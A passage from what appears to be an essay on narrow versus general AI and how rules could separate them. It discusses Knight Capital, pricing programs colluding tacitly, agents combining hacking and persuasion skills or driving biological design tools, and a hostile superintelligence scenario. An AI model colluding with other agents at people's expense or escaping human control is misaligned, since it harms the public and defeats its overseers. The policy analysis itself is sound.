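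This was ordinary software, not AI, but it had the properties that matter here. It did one job and understood nothing else, and it acted without waiting for approval. Its narrowness didn't limit the loss, because that depended on how fast it lost money and how long people took to stop it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{rate} \times \text{time to stop}.$$

Knight lost an average of about \$170,000 a second. An automatic halt to trading after a \$2 million loss would have stopped it in roughly 12 seconds. The Commission found that the firm lacked adequate controls of this kind.

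Developers therefore have to prevent such accidents by adding a separate limit on speed, total exposure or autonomy. Testing helps less than it does with face matching, because the fault lay in how Knight installed the program, and testing the new code alone would not have revealed it. The loss also stayed within the firm's field. The software could bankrupt its owner, but it had no way to resist being switched off, so people could stop the damage and investigate the cause.

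### Narrow systems that work together

Bengio and colleagues worry that two agents might each achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense. Nobody would have to program them to cooperate, since this could follow from each agent competently pursuing its own objective.

Narrow systems could do this in a modest way. Suppose that two petrol stations each use a program to set prices. If both charge a high price, each earns 10 a week, in thousands of dollars. A station that undercuts the other earns 18 that week, but the other then lowers its price too, and both earn 5 a week from then on. Let $\delta$ be the value that a program places on next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price high pays if

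$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 18 + \frac{5\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 8/13$, or about 0.62. Programs that care about the future more than this can do best by keeping prices high for as long as both continue, and drivers pay more. Neither program has to know anything about the other except its prices.

But together the two programs can only set prices. To threaten human control, narrow agents would need dangerous combined skills and a way to exchange more than a number. A chess engine and a weather model have neither. An agent that finds security flaws and another that writes persuasive messages might have both, especially if they communicate in ordinary language. Each might pass a safety test alone, so testers would have to examine the combination, and 57 tools already make 1,596 pairs.

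In practice a general model is more likely to do the combining. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, considers what happens when AI agents gain access to software for biological design. People once needed specialist training to run such software. Teran reports that coding agents can now turn general instructions into the necessary commands, though the companies' safeguards often block legitimate researchers as well. Many more people, and the agents themselves, can now use the narrow tool, even though its own capabilities haven't changed.

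Some experts told Teran that efforts to connect general models with biological tools had paused, possibly because of policies at Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026, however, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that can work with more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Only approved customers can use it. Relins and Birks propose assessing a whole chain of models and tools as general AI if a general model performs any step in it.

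### Other people's AI

Pessimists can rightly object that even if developers solved all of these problems, and every narrow system in the world were well tested and well guarded, somebody could still build an unlimited AI. Better defences might not be enough to protect people from it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a hostile superintelligence that releases a new virus. Even with help from a friendly superintelligence, people might need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine, and many would die in the meantime.

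The example also shows that the objection isn't specific to limited AI. A perfectly obedient superintelligence wouldn't stop other developers either, unless its owners used it to police them. A safer design for a nuclear power station doesn't prevent anyone from making a bomb, but nobody counts this against the design, because that is the job of inspectors and treaties. The case for limited AI likewise depends on rules as well as technology. Bengio and colleagues say much the same about their own proposal, which they think can't remove the risks without legislation and international treaties.

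Good narrow tools might make such rules easier to accept, because a country that already has excellent medical and scientific software gives up less by banning general superintelligence. But a company that limits itself voluntarily may lose customers to less careful competitors, given the commercial pressure towards agents. National bans have a similar weakness because, as Aguirre notes, developers can generally get around a local ban by moving elsewhere. He thinks that at least China and the United States would each have to decide not to build superintelligence and then agree on how to verify each other's compliance.

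### Where rules draw the line

Lawmakers also have to decide which systems a rule covers, and they can base that on what a system does or on how much computing went into it. The European Union's AI Act starts with what a system does, defining a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer sells it. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test that combines the amount of computing used in training with the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather, even if training took a great deal of computing.

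Aguirre's main rule would forbid any model whose training took more than $10^{27}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and any system that runs faster than $10^{20}$ operations per second. A computer running at that speed would need $10^7$ seconds, or 116 days, to perform $10^{27}$ operations. No company had trained a model that large when he proposed the cap in March 2025. He prefers to limit computing rather than capability because inspectors can count operations and because very few companies make the specialised chips. Manufacturers could design the chips to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed permission.

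His method of counting closes one obvious loophole. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's total includes the computing that went into the large one. It leaves another open, since trial models that people discard don't count towards the total. The cap would also become harder to enforce. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. If that continued for ten years, the cost would fall to

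$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

of its original level, about a thirty-fifth, and many more organisations could afford a dangerous system. Better algorithms add to the problem, so he would let an international agency lower the cap.

The draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025 also limits the computing used to train AI, but sets a much lower cap than Aguirre does. It would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, to slow the progress that makes any fixed cap obsolete.

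Two imaginary models show how these rules differ. One is a weather model that took more than $10^{27}$ FLOP to train and can output only forecasts. The other is a general agent that took less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, thanks to better algorithms, but can write software and carry out long plans.

| Rule | Enormous weather model | Small general agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition | Not general-purpose | General-purpose, though the rough computing test could miss a very small one |
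| Aguirre's caps | Forbidden | Allowed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbidden unless it gets an exception | Allowed if it is small enough |

The caps misclassify both models, at least if the aim is to separate narrow systems from general ones. Misclassifying the weather model may not matter much in practice. Aguirre says AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, so few useful narrow systems are likely to come near his cap. Misclassifying the small agent is more serious, and this kind of error will become more common as algorithms improve.

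Aguirre knows that computing is a crude measure, so he adds four tiers of regulation below the caps, based on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has one, so developers could train it freely, and regulators would set requirements for its release according to the risk. The small agent has at least two, so its developer would have to register it before training and pass independent safety audits before releasing it. If it also matched human experts across many subjects, it would need approval before training began. Aguirre would also make developers of the most dangerous systems legally liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. This proposal is weaker because a system could escape the rule just by using little enough computing, as the small agent probably would.

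The tiers and the EU definition treat both imaginary models sensibly, but they would have trouble with a narrow system for designing viruses. Such a system has only one of Aguirre's three properties, and it isn't general-purpose under the EU definition. Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The tiers and the definition may also miss many of the tools that RAND rated red. A rule about generality addresses loss of control, but governments need a separate rule about dangerous subjects to deal with misuse.

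All these rules also depend on what regulators count as the system. Relins and Birks insist that a system must be classified as narrow or general by its underlying model, not by the product built around it. Microsoft's AI panel of doctors would therefore count as general. If regulators judged the product instead, companies could make almost any general model count as narrow by selling it for one purpose.

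No major government is known to have adopted a cap like Aguirre's or MIRI's by late 2026, and no leading AI company has promised to build only narrow systems. The EU has come closest to writing the distinction between narrow and general AI into law, but its AI Act defines general models in order to impose duties on their makers, not to ban the models. Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI and for not treating superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but the government has since rescinded it. Microsoft has said it may have to give up some generality, without saying how much.

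Companies have been more willing to limit who can use a model than what it can do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected security partners access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at breaking into computers. According to Teran, reports of unauthorised access followed within days.
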